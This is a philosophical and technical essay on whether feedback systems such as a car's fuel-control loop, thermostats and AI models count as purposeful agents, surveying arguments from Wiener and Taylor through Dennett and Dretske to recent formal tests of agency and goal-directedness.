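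"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" ranks purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it needs. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction. Hitting a moving target with a stone is second-order, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. The fuel loop belongs with the amoeba, since it reacts to a mixture the engine has already burned. The Phalanx gun belongs with the stone-thrower because it has to fire at where a missile will be.

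One comparison by Rosenblueth and colleagues fits the engine closely. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, tries to lift a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings from side to side, further each time, until the water spills. A machine that follows a light and overshoots badly at each correction will miss in the same way. The fuel loop also overshoots, because of its transport delay, but its swings stay small. Because the same analysis worked for patients and machines, the researchers saw no reason to reserve the word "purpose" for living things.

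### Taylor's objection

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor replied that their definitions were far too broad. He noted that a static object "behaves", on their definition, if other things move around it. He also observed that they never define "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. Every process that stops leaves its object in some relationship to something, so if a boulder rolls downhill and stops against a wall, the word "correlation" does not rule out the wall as its goal.

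Requiring feedback should exclude the boulder. Taylor responded by imagining a ship pulling in a torpedo by a rope tied to the torpedo's nose. The torpedo will reach the ship, and if a wave knocks it sideways, the rope will pull it back into line. This towed torpedo seems to meet the definition just as well as one that steers itself.

The 1943 definition can exclude this torpedo because the ship supplies the energy, which makes the behaviour passive. But a thermostat doesn't supply the heat for a room either. The flush toilet, which *The Things We Do* uses as its first example of a feedback-control device, refills to a set level using pressure from the water main. Whether the thermostat and the toilet behave actively depends on whether the furnace and the water main count as part of the object.

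Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on human purposes. This objection is harder to answer. Someone who knows what a catalytic converter does will say that the fuel loop aims at a lambda of 1. But a crack beside the sensor can make a balanced mixture look lean, and the loop will then hold lambda at about 0.97 just as steadily. Judging by behaviour alone, its goal is now 0.97. We can say that the loop is missing its original goal rather than meeting a new one only if we refer to what the engineers wanted.

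In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. They thought some of his points were merely verbal, and they criticised him for not offering his own account of purpose. Their best reply is an example quoted in *The Things We Do*, in which a car chases a man along a road to run him down. Does it matter much to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or a system of mechanical sensors and controls is steering? The man has to dodge in either case, although he could also try shouting if the driver were human.

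Taylor accepted that he owed them an account of purpose. He held that behaviour is purposeful when an agent does it because they desire something and believe the behaviour will help to get it. He used "desire" and "believe" broadly. A man whose chair collapses under him may be said to have believed that it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. On this account, the fuel loop's behaviour is purposeful only if the loop can have beliefs and desires.

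### Can a thermostat believe anything?

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argues that even a thermostat can have beliefs. He holds that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He concedes that anyone with a program's full listing could work out its behaviour by simulation, without any concept of belief. But people often cannot observe a program's state, and simulation may be far too slow.

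McCarthy (1983) allows a thermostat three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK. Its one goal, as gigasquid (2012) puts it in *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks*, is "The room should be OK". A fuel loop with a switching sensor would have only two beliefs, "too lean" and "too rich". It has no state for "OK", which is one reason it never stops adjusting.

McCarthy points out that people often fix a machine by working out which of its beliefs is false, then examining only enough detail to find how the machine represents that belief and what caused it. The Hyundai Elantra's computer "believed" that the engine's mixture was lean, and the technician could show that this was probably false without reading the fuel program.

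McCarthy also suggests a test for deliberate action, under which a machine's output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. Applying the test requires a simplified theory in which the intention can be changed while everything else stays the same. He compares this to two ski instructors who disagree about whether a pupil would have stayed upright with bent knees. They can settle this by watching a film of the fall, because they share a theory of skiing.

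If a controller's set-point is its intention, a thermostat passes the test, since turning the dial down keeps the furnace off. The standard fuel controller does badly, because the average mixture hardly moved when Andersson and Eriksson gave it a different set-point. It would be strange to conclude that thermostats act more deliberately than engine computers. Applied this way, the test seems to measure how well a controller follows its set-point, which a controller could do without having any intentions.

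The philosopher John Searle thought that people speak metaphorically when they attribute mental states to tools such as thermostats. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines a man who knows no Chinese but follows rules, written in English, for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The man's answers pass for a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He thinks it obvious that his car and his adding machine understand nothing. In his view, people say that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature because tools are extensions of human purposes, so people extend to them their own intentionality, the philosophers' word for the way a thought is about something.

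McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, ascribes beliefs to thermostats but not to telephones, light switches or calculators. Searle, in *Can Computers Think*, called the thermostat claim his "all-time favourite" among exaggerated claims for computers. McCarthy ascribes beliefs only where this is the best way to express what somebody knows about a system. For example, an adult might tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child can use this explanation without knowing anything about circuits. McCarthy compares thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system if every set had either no members or one member, but a number system should still include 0 and 1.

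McCarthy and Searle contradict each other less than it seems, because McCarthy is describing when a way of talking is useful to someone, while Searle is asking what is really in the machine. The candle will switch the furnace off whichever of them is right, just as air leaking in beside an oxygen sensor will make the engine run rich. But the child may need to think of the thermostat as having beliefs and the heating engineer may not. On McCarthy's view, then, whether it is useful to ascribe beliefs depends on who is asking, and few people would accept that about their own beliefs.

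Daniel Dennett tried to keep the usefulness of ascribing beliefs while making belief depend less on the observer. He described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of nature. From the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended. From the intentional stance, one works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will act rationally. Dennett held that a believer is simply a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail. This excludes a lectern, because anyone can predict that it will stay where it is without supposing that it wants to. Others have since put Dennett's idea into mathematical form.

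Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) argues that the beliefs of a simple thermostat are barely about temperature, because the same mechanism could control the level of water in a tank if someone connected it to a float and a valve. Suppose engineers gradually add several ways to sense heat, cameras to see whether people are shivering, and the ability to order fuel. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without alteration, and it makes more sense to say that its states are about the room. In the end it would be hard to deny that it had beliefs, but Dennett could find no step at which they first appeared, so he included the thermostat as the simplest case of a system with beliefs.

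The same argument applies to the fuel loop. Its few lines of code would water a plant if they were connected to a moisture probe and a tap, with the threshold changed. In a real car, the computer also uses an air-flow measurement, temperature sensors and a second oxygen sensor, which tie "lean" more firmly to the mixture. Even so, the intentional stance leads to a bad prediction about the Elantra. A person who believed the front sensor was stuck would stop relying on it, but the computer stored a code for that fault and kept adding fuel. Predicting this requires knowing how the program works, which means using the design stance.

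### Whose reasons are they?

The philosopher Fred Dretske looked for the difference in how a system came to be wired. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a room cools, a metal strip in the thermostat bends, a contact closes and the furnace comes on. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, because it explains why the furnace came on at that moment. The structuring cause is that somebody connected the strip to the furnace, which explains why the bending strip turns on a furnace and not, say, a radio. In a later paper, Dretske gave the example of a terrorist who plants a bomb in a general's car. The general triggers the explosion by turning the key, but turning the key causes an explosion only because the terrorist planted the bomb.

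When the oxygen sensor's voltage is low, the controller adds fuel, because engineers who knew that a low voltage indicates a lean mixture programmed it to do so. The link between low voltage and a lean mixture helps explain the controller's design, but only because the engineers knew about it. On Dretske's view, the reasons for this response belong to the engineers rather than the controller.

He thought that learning could change this. Suppose a bird eats a certain kind of butterfly and gets sick. Afterwards, the brain state that registers such butterflies makes the bird turn away from them. That state came to control the bird's movements because of what it indicates, and no engineer had to know anything about it. The bird therefore has its own reason for turning away.

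A car's long-term fuel trim also changes with experience, but this probably isn't enough to give the car reasons of its own. The trim alters how much fuel the engine receives, but low voltage still leads to more fuel, just as it did when the car left the factory. A program trained by reward is a harder case. During training, some of its internal states may gain control over its outputs because of what they indicate. Dretske's account seems to imply that such a program has reasons of its own, even though people chose the reward.

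Evolution presents a similar difficulty, since it also wires animals from outside. Some moths dive when they hear a bat, without having learned to. Dretske answered that natural selection explains why such moths exist today, but not why a particular moth has its wiring, which is explained by its genes. A creature of pure instinct would therefore have no more reasons of its own than a thermostat. This view is consistent, though it may be hard to believe of an animal escaping from a bat.

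A simpler version of Dretske's idea is that a thermostat's decision belongs jointly to its designer and the householder. The designer worked out when a room needs heat and built the conclusion into the device, and the householder set the dial. In the engine's case, the engineers chose the ratio of 14.7, the threshold of 0.45 volts and the size of each step, and the driver controls how much air comes in.

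This is an accurate list of who chose what, but the engineers chose only a rule. They never considered whether one particular car with clogged injectors should receive 5.26% more fuel. The program set that amount later from the sensor's reading, without their involvement. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon is in much the same position regarding the truck it eventually hits.

If a decision belongs to whoever wired the system that makes it, then many of a person's decisions belong to their parents and teachers. Evolution is less of a problem for this argument, because it has no reasons and so the decision could not pass to it. But parents do have reasons, and hardly anyone thinks that an adult's choice of career is really their mother's decision. One difference is that an adult can come to reject what their parents taught them, while a fuel loop cannot reject its target air-fuel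 ratio of 14.7.

Training also weakens the designer's claim. Developers who train a system choose the data and a measure of success, but often cannot predict what the system will do with a given input. Alan Turing foresaw something like this in a 1947 lecture, where he described a machine that modified its own instructions until they were unrecognizable. He compared it to a pupil who starts from a teacher's lessons and goes well beyond them, and he thought people would then have to regard the machine as intelligent.

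The designer has the strongest claim to have made the decision when they foresaw that kind of case and fixed the response to it, as with the fuel loop and Volkswagen's test detector. That claim weakens as a system gives responses that nobody worked out in advance.

Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, discusses the view that the agency of machines is parasitic on human agency, and points out that a parasitic agent would still be able to act. For example, a torpedo still turns towards the ship, even though its purpose may come entirely from the navy that launched it.

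### Insects as typical agents

In most of these arguments, people are the standard against which machines are compared. Don Ross instead argues in *Why people are atypical agents* (2002) that simple systems governed by feedback, such as insects, are the typical agents. People are agents only "by extension", as countries and corporations are.

Ross argues that this makes the use of the word more consistent, and the argument has some merit. If an agent is something that steadily pursues its goals, an insect fits the description better than a person who wants both to smoke and to quit. A person's aims at twenty may also have little in common with their aims at sixty. In that respect a person is rather like a country whose parties take turns in government. The fuel loop is even steadier than an insect because it has only one goal. But this may make it too simple to be a typical agent, since even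 an insect has to stop feeding to escape.

Alex Flint comes to a similar view from the engineering side. In *Feedback is central to agency*, he suggests that an agent is a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of its own behaviour, and which moves the whole system around it towards a target configuration in a wide variety of environments. A driverless car that follows a fixed list of turns on an empty road doesn't qualify. Flint calls thermostats and PID controllers adaptive systems, and the fuel loop would be one too. He puts cars that search among possible plans in a more powerful class, but he doesn't think sophisticated behaviour requires search. As far as anyone knows, a tree doesn't search through plans, yet it replaces a lost limb, grows less where something blocks the light and shifts its roots when its water source moves.

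The fuel loop compensates for worn injectors and changes in fuel, but unlike the tree, it has only one thing to adjust. If agency depends on the range of conditions in which a system reaches its target, the loop has a little agency, but far less than the tree.

Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, argues that organisms are collections of negative-feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. This would solve Taylor's problem of identifying the goal, because the goal would be a certain reading. On this view, a fuel loop with a leak beside its sensor is succeeding, since the reading keeps crossing the threshold as it should. Human goals may not work like this. If a dieter learns that the bathroom scale reads three kilograms too low, they will aim for a different number, because they wanted to lose weight. The fuel loop has no further aim that would give it a reason to change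 its target.

Others accept that simple systems have goals but deny that this makes them agents. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea identify goal-directed behaviour by persistence, which is returning to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity, which is finding that course from different starting points. The fuel loop has both. But they apply the term so broadly that even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom. They reserve agency for systems whose guidance comes mainly from inside. They contrast a swimmer carried out by a current with one who swims out to escape noisy children. Both move steadily away from the beach, but only the second is directed by their own wants.

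This is hard to apply to the engine. Oxygen in the exhaust guides the fuel loop, and the exhaust is outside the computer but inside the car. The computer therefore looks like the swimmer in the current, while the car as a whole looks a little more like the swimmer who wants some quiet. Babcock and McShea treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how many layers of control a system contains, so they could perhaps allow the car a small amount. The answer still depends on where one draws the boundary, as it did with the thermostat and its furnace.

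### Doing something and having it happen

Philosophers of action usually begin with a different contrast, between what a person does, such as raising a hand to greet a friend, and what merely happens to them, such as the hand rising because of a magnetic pulse to the brain. Wong separates the question of whether a particular movement is an action from the question of whether the thing that moves can act at all, and the second has to be answered first. One can draw a similar contrast for a machine, between an output that it learned to produce and one that results from a glitch. In the engine, the two cases would be extra fuel injected on the loop's signal and extra fuel from an injector that has stuck open. But Wong warns that distinguishing such cases doesn't show that the machine is active in any substantial sense.

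Wong's other example of something that merely happens is the knee-jerk reflex, and this reflex corrects an error. A tap below the kneecap stretches the thigh muscle, sensors in the muscle detect the stretch, and the muscle contracts, which shortens it again. Harry Frankfurt made a similar point in his essay *The Problem of Action* (1978) about how a person's pupils widen as the light fades. He was willing to call this movement purposive because it adjusts to circumstances, but he attributed it to a mechanism inside the person rather than to the person.

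Frankfurt held that a movement is an action only if the agent guides it. He thought guidance need not take effort. A driver coasting downhill, content with the car's speed and direction, may not touch the controls for some time, but is still guiding the car because they are ready to intervene. He also didn't think guidance requires human reasoning. A spider walking across a table guides the movement of its legs, but not if a boy has tied strings to them and is pulling them.

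Elizabeth Anscombe set a stricter condition, holding that an action is intentional only if the agent can say why they did it. Engine computers don't meet that condition, but neither do babies or spiders, and Wong notes that treating healthy adults as the standard for all agency has recently drawn heavy criticism.

If Frankfurt is right, correcting an error isn't enough for action, even inside a creature that does act. The fuel loop looks very much like the pupil's mechanism. But we can distinguish what the pupil's mechanism does from what the person does, because the person can also turn away or put on sunglasses. The rest of the car's electronics consists of more loops, with nothing that corresponds to the person.

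Ross could reply that a spider may also contain nothing but loops, and Frankfurt accepts that spiders move their own legs. The difference between the spider and the pupil must then lie in how the loops work together. When something blocks its path, a spider can stop, turn round or try another way, using all eight legs. The closest equivalent in the engine is the outer loop, which partly controls the inner one, but only to hold the rear sensor's voltage steady.

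## Can behaviour alone tell an agent from a device?

An observer who cannot open a machine can still record what goes into it and what comes out. Several researchers have turned Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as rational, into a calculation. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same record. One can describe the system as a device, by giving its input-output mapping directly, or as an agent, by giving a goal and assuming that the system does whatever serves that goal best. Any system fits both descriptions to some extent. The method calculates the probability that an observer should assign to each after watching the system for a while.

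### Weighing two descriptions

Let *x* be the inputs that the system has received so far and *y* the outputs it has produced. If the observer starts by thinking an agent and a device equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{\tfrac12 M_g(y\mid x)}{\tfrac12 M_g(y\mid x)+\tfrac12 M_d(y\mid x)}=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

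Here *M*<sub>d</sub>(*y* | *x*) is how probable those outputs would be, given the inputs, if the system were some device. *M*<sub>g</sub>(*y* | *x*) is how probable they would be if it were some agent. The observer doesn't know which device or which agent it might be, so each of these is a weighted average:

$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x),\qquad M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x)$$

In the average for devices, *d* is one possible mapping, *d*(*y* | *x*) is the probability it gives to the outputs, and *w*<sub>d</sub> is the weight the observer gave that mapping beforehand. In the average for agents, *u* is one possible goal, written as a function that scores outcomes, and *w*<sub>u</sub> is its weight. *π*<sub>u</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a system pursuing *u* would have produced those outputs. Each set of weights adds up to 1.

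At each step, an agent in this model takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − *ε*, and some other action with probability *ε*. Orseau and colleagues average the probability of the agent's path over every error rate *ε* from 0 to 1. Suppose there are four possible moves at each step and only one is best. A path of 20 best moves then has a probability of 1/21. If two of the moves are mistakes, the probability falls to 1 in 35,910, but this is still far higher than the 1 in 1.1 trillion chance that a system moving at random would take the same path. A goal can therefore explain a path quite well even if the path includes some mistakes.

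### Six paths through a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A yellow triangle can move up, down, left or right, and the experimenter chooses its path. The agent model has four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon. Each goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 anywhere else.

In the device model, the triangle's next move depends on what is directly in front of it and the direction of its last move. The cell in front can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons, so with four directions there are 24 situations. A deterministic device assigns a move to each situation, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible devices. The model also allows for departures from these assigned moves.

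The device model explains a path well if the triangle always does the same thing in the same situation. If the triangle turns right at every step across open ground, only four situations arise, and each comes up six times in 24 steps. The device model gives that path a probability of (1/84)⁴, or about 1 in 50 million, compared with 1 in 280 trillion for random moves.

The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability. A smaller number means a better explanation, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

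| Path | As a device | As an agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| A roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Changing goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

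The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The agent description still explained the route much better than the device description, because the balloon is so hard to reach that the triangle probably wouldn't have got there without aiming for it. A rule about turning at walls explains the wall-following path better than any of the four goals does, although someone might take that path as a sign that the triangle wants to avoid walls.

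For the path that changes goals, Orseau and colleagues used an agent model that allows occasional switches between goals. If the model doesn't allow switches, the agent figure rises to 92.14 and the device description scores better. Whether a wandering path looks purposeful therefore depends on whether the observer allowed in advance for changes of goal.

The formula also has no category for systems that are neither agents nor devices. It gives a probability of 0.92 that a device produced the random path, but only because the device description scored less badly than the agent description. Guessing each move at random would score 138.63, which is better than either.

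This is a toy experiment with a handful of paths that the researchers chose to illustrate clear cases. They did not compare the results with human judgements, though they suggested doing so. The device model also cannot represent the triangle's position, so it was unlikely to explain a long trip to a balloon.

### Counting bits

Equal weights work for four balloons, but not for the set of all conceivable mappings or goals. For the general case, Orseau and colleagues propose giving each mapping or goal a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where *ℓ* is the length in bits of its description in some programming language. Each extra bit halves the starting weight, which favours shorter descriptions.

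They apply this to examples from Dennett, including a falling stone and a thermostat. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola a falling stone follows, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain that path. A thermostat is a borderline case because it can be described about equally simply as a device that starts heating if the temperature is below the setting or as an agent that keeps the temperature close to the setting.

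Their third example is the policy network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network takes in a board position and outputs a move, and it plays well even without the full program's search through future moves. Like the thermostat, it is purely reactive. But a description of its mapping from positions to moves would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its goal, winning at Go, is very easy to state. Orseau and colleagues conclude that there is a strong case for describing it as an agent.

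Some invented numbers show how this works. If a device description of length *ℓ*<sub>d</sub> and an agent description of length *ℓ*<sub>g</sub> both predict every output exactly, and no other description matters, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{agent})=\frac{1}{1+2^{\,\ell_g-\ell_d}}$$

If the engine's fuel rule, "add fuel if lean, cut it if rich", and the goal "keep the mixture balanced" each take 60 bits to express, the probability that the loop is an agent is exactly one half. Watching the engine for longer can't change that, because both descriptions predict the same outputs. If another programming language could express the goal in 57 bits, with the rule still taking 60, the probability would rise to 8/9. If the goal took 63 bits, it would fall to 1/9. The engine is the same in each case, so for a system this simple the answer depends mainly on the observer's programming language.

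For the game-playing network, suppose the mapping takes 10 million bits and the goal takes 1,000. The network doesn't always play the best move, so the goal predicts its moves imperfectly. Suppose specifying each move takes another 3 bits. After 10,000 moves, the agent description takes 31,000 bits and the device description 10 million. The odds in favour of an agent are then 2 to the power of 9,969,000, and no reasonable change of language would reverse them.

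But the 3 bits a move keep adding up, whereas the mapping predicts every move without any more bits. After about 3.3 million moves, the device description becomes the shorter one. On these numbers, the network looks like an agent to anyone who watches a few thousand games, but like a device to someone who watches long enough to learn its particular mistakes. This is one way in which the definition is relative, as Orseau and colleagues call it.

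Orseau and colleagues also point out a technical problem with these weights. An agent description includes only the goal, because the model supplies the planning needed to turn a goal into actions. A device description could include its own planner and state the same goal, so it would never need to be longer than the agent description by more than the length of the planner. This limits the advantage that any agent can have. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising descriptions for the computing time they use. Devices would then be penalised for planning while agents would not, and everything might start to look like an agent, so they suggest a heavier penalty on long goals as well. The grid experiments use neither penalty.

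### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this approach. First, a very simple system has too few possible behaviours for a goal to shorten its description. The fuel loop, for example, has two sensor readings and two responses, so without memory there are only four possible rules, and two bits are enough to pick one out. Second, the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is ideal for blocking the water, so an observer might wrongly conclude that it was trying to.

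They propose instead to define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the ground is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, and if it heads left, 0.30. If an experimenter makes the ice worse, so that the mouse slips three times in four, heading left gives the better chance. A mouse that has had enough trials to learn about the new ice will switch to heading left, which is evidence that it had been heading right in order to get the cheese.

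Similar experiments can distinguish what the mouse wants from what it merely uses. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, the mouse no longer has any reason to respond to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built on such experiments correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a causal model, given five assumptions, some of them strong. For example, agents must always choose the option with the highest expected utility, and the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. When the assumptions fail, the procedure can give wrong results. For instance, it treats a person and a robot that share exactly the same goal as a single agent.

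The fuel loop fails the test because its rule never changes. Suppose somebody reverses the injectors' response, so that a command for more fuel delivers less. The engine begins slightly lean, and the computer raises its correction by 0.5%. This makes the mixture leaner, so the computer raises the correction again. After about fifty steps the correction reaches its limit of 25%, the engine is receiving only three quarters of the fuel it needs, and lambda is 1.33. If the first reading had been rich, the correction would have gone the other way until lambda was 0.80. The long-term trim doesn't help, because it only stores the same mistaken correction.

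Kenton and colleagues describe the same failure in a thermostat connected to a heater that now cools the room. Its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the heater. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. The fuel loop also counts as an agent when combined with its engineer, who would swap two signs in the program if they knew about the injectors. In a sense, so does a mine combined with its manufacturer, who would change the design after learning that the explosive was inert, although a mine already in the ground would react to a footstep as before. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

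They say the same about programs that learn from reward. The training process is an agent because training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the finished policy generally is not, since it no longer changes. By this reasoning, AlphaGo's policy network, taken on its own, fails the test. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would still play for more territory.

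Orseau et al. and Kenton et al. therefore disagree about the same network. Assuming that the network is trying to win is a good way to predict its next move in an ordinary game, but the assumption fails if the rules change. The causal test can reveal this because it doesn't rely only on what the network does under normal conditions.

The causal test may also be too easy to pass. An engineer could add a few lines to the fuel program so that it makes a small adjustment, waits for the exhaust to reach the sensor and reverses the adjustment's direction if the reading has moved the wrong way. The new program would cope with reversed injectors, so it would pass the test, at least for that change, but it still wouldn't compare any options. One could also object that its policy never changed, because the instruction to reverse direction was already part of the program.

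### Measuring goal-directedness

Instead of sorting systems into agents and devices, one can measure how strongly a system's behaviour points towards a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among *n* actions, their measure is

$$\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(D\mid s)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

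Here *s* is what the system observes and *D* is the action it takes. The model *π*<sub>β</sub> is an imaginary agent that favours actions according to how well they serve the goal, and does so more strongly as *β* rises. 𝔼 is the average over what the system actually does, and the maximum is reached at the *β* for which the model best predicts that behaviour.

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and that a system scores zero if it behaves randomly or is scored on something it cannot affect.

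The experiments were small and used a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff. The score for the intended goal fell as the agents made more random moves. It also fell when the goal became easier to reach, since success then gives less evidence that anything was aiming for it.

The fuel loop scores the full 0.69 on this measure for each correction because, ignoring the transport delay, it always changes the fuel in the direction that improves the mixture. Orseau and colleagues would still be undecided about it, because they compare the goal with a simple rule, whereas MacDermott and colleagues compare it only with chance. Reversing the injectors doesn't lower the score. The loop then makes the mixture worse every time, and a system that reliably does the worst thing is as predictable from the goal as one that reliably does the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give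 such behaviour a negative score, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity.

The score also depends on what the observer measures. If the chosen variable is the system's own output, every deterministic system scores as perfectly goal-directed, because its goal can always be described as producing exactly that output. If the observer leaves out what the system is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

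Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures of this kind confuse goal-directedness with ability. A poor chess player may be trying as hard as a good one. They define goal-directedness as

$$\frac{A-B}{C-B}$$

Here *A* is the system's average performance on a task, *B* is the average for a system that acts at random, and *C* is the best average that any system with the same abilities could achieve. Suppose random choices would produce a 15 cm tower, a model builds one of 16.5 cm, and it could have reached 17.5 cm by using its abilities fully. Its score is 1.5 divided by 2.5, or 0.6.

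Researchers tested language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, using simulated blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. In one task, a model had to find the two tallest blocks and stack them. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. They estimated heights much better when that was the whole task. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

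Companies have since released much stronger models, so the scores are out of date, but the distinction between trying and succeeding still matters. The distinction is hard to draw in practice because the researchers have to infer a model's abilities from its behaviour on the smaller tasks. A model that takes too few measurements on both the smaller tasks and the full task will seem less able rather than less goal-directed. The fuel loop would presumably score close to 1, since it always uses the one ability it has.

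Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran an experiment that resembles the causal test. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, find its way across a grid presented as text. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs.

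That drop suggests that the model was mostly fetching the key to reach the goal. But when there was no door, making the key useless, 75% of its wrong moves were still towards the key. In another test, with two equally short routes to the goal, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67% of runs. These results come from one fairly small model in one kind of puzzle, but they show that a system can respond sensibly to a change in what its actions achieve and still be influenced by an object that merely looks useful.

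### Does it depend on who is looking?

The answer has so far depended on the observer's programming language, the choice of variables and whether the designers count as part of the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no test can avoid this kind of dependence. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires a choice that the system doesn't settle.

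There can be more than one reasonable place to draw an agent's boundary. A person who taps the ground with a stick, for example, may or may not count the stick as part of themselves. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables an observer includes in the causal model. Goals also depend on the observer's assumptions. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves exactly as if its goal were to keep the room at 20°, and one can even say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, an observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

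Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. The fuel loop changes its output but not its rule, so it adapts only if a change in output is enough. If the rule must change, the modified loop that reverses its own direction adapts when the direction is part of the rule, but not when the rule is the whole program, which stays the same.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They have not yet given a mathematical definition of a frame or a proof that agency depends on one, and they leave open how to choose between frames.

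*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective, and therefore not an objective feature of a system. That conclusion doesn't quite follow. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but once we choose, there is a correct answer. However, physicists have an exact rule for converting one speed into the other, and nobody has a comparable rule for agency.

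Kagan and colleagues suggest looking at how a system processes information. They distinguish systems that only react, systems that also have memory but follow a fixed rule, and systems whose own activity changes the rule. On their account, only the last kind could be agents, though they don't claim that changing the rule is enough. Here too, the answer seems to depend on how one describes the system. One of their examples of a changing rule is a circuit element in which two slow variables adjust how strongly it responds and around what level. The car's long-term fuel trim does something similar, so the engine computer might qualify. But one could equally call the trim a memory and the program a fixed rule, in which case the computer would not qualify.

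### What behaviour leaves out

Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour is not enough to establish a system's goals, for two reasons. A system that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it, as Everitt and colleagues also observed. A system with the wrong goal may behave well whenever good behaviour happens to serve that goal, so an observer who sees only good behaviour cannot tell it from a system with the right goal. Kagan and colleagues add that luck can hide ability, as when the best poker player at the table gets bad cards and loses.

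*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of describing a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one. This seems right for the game-playing network, where the alternative description is a list of millions of numbers. It is less convincing for the fuel loop, because the engineers already have a short and complete account of how the loop works.

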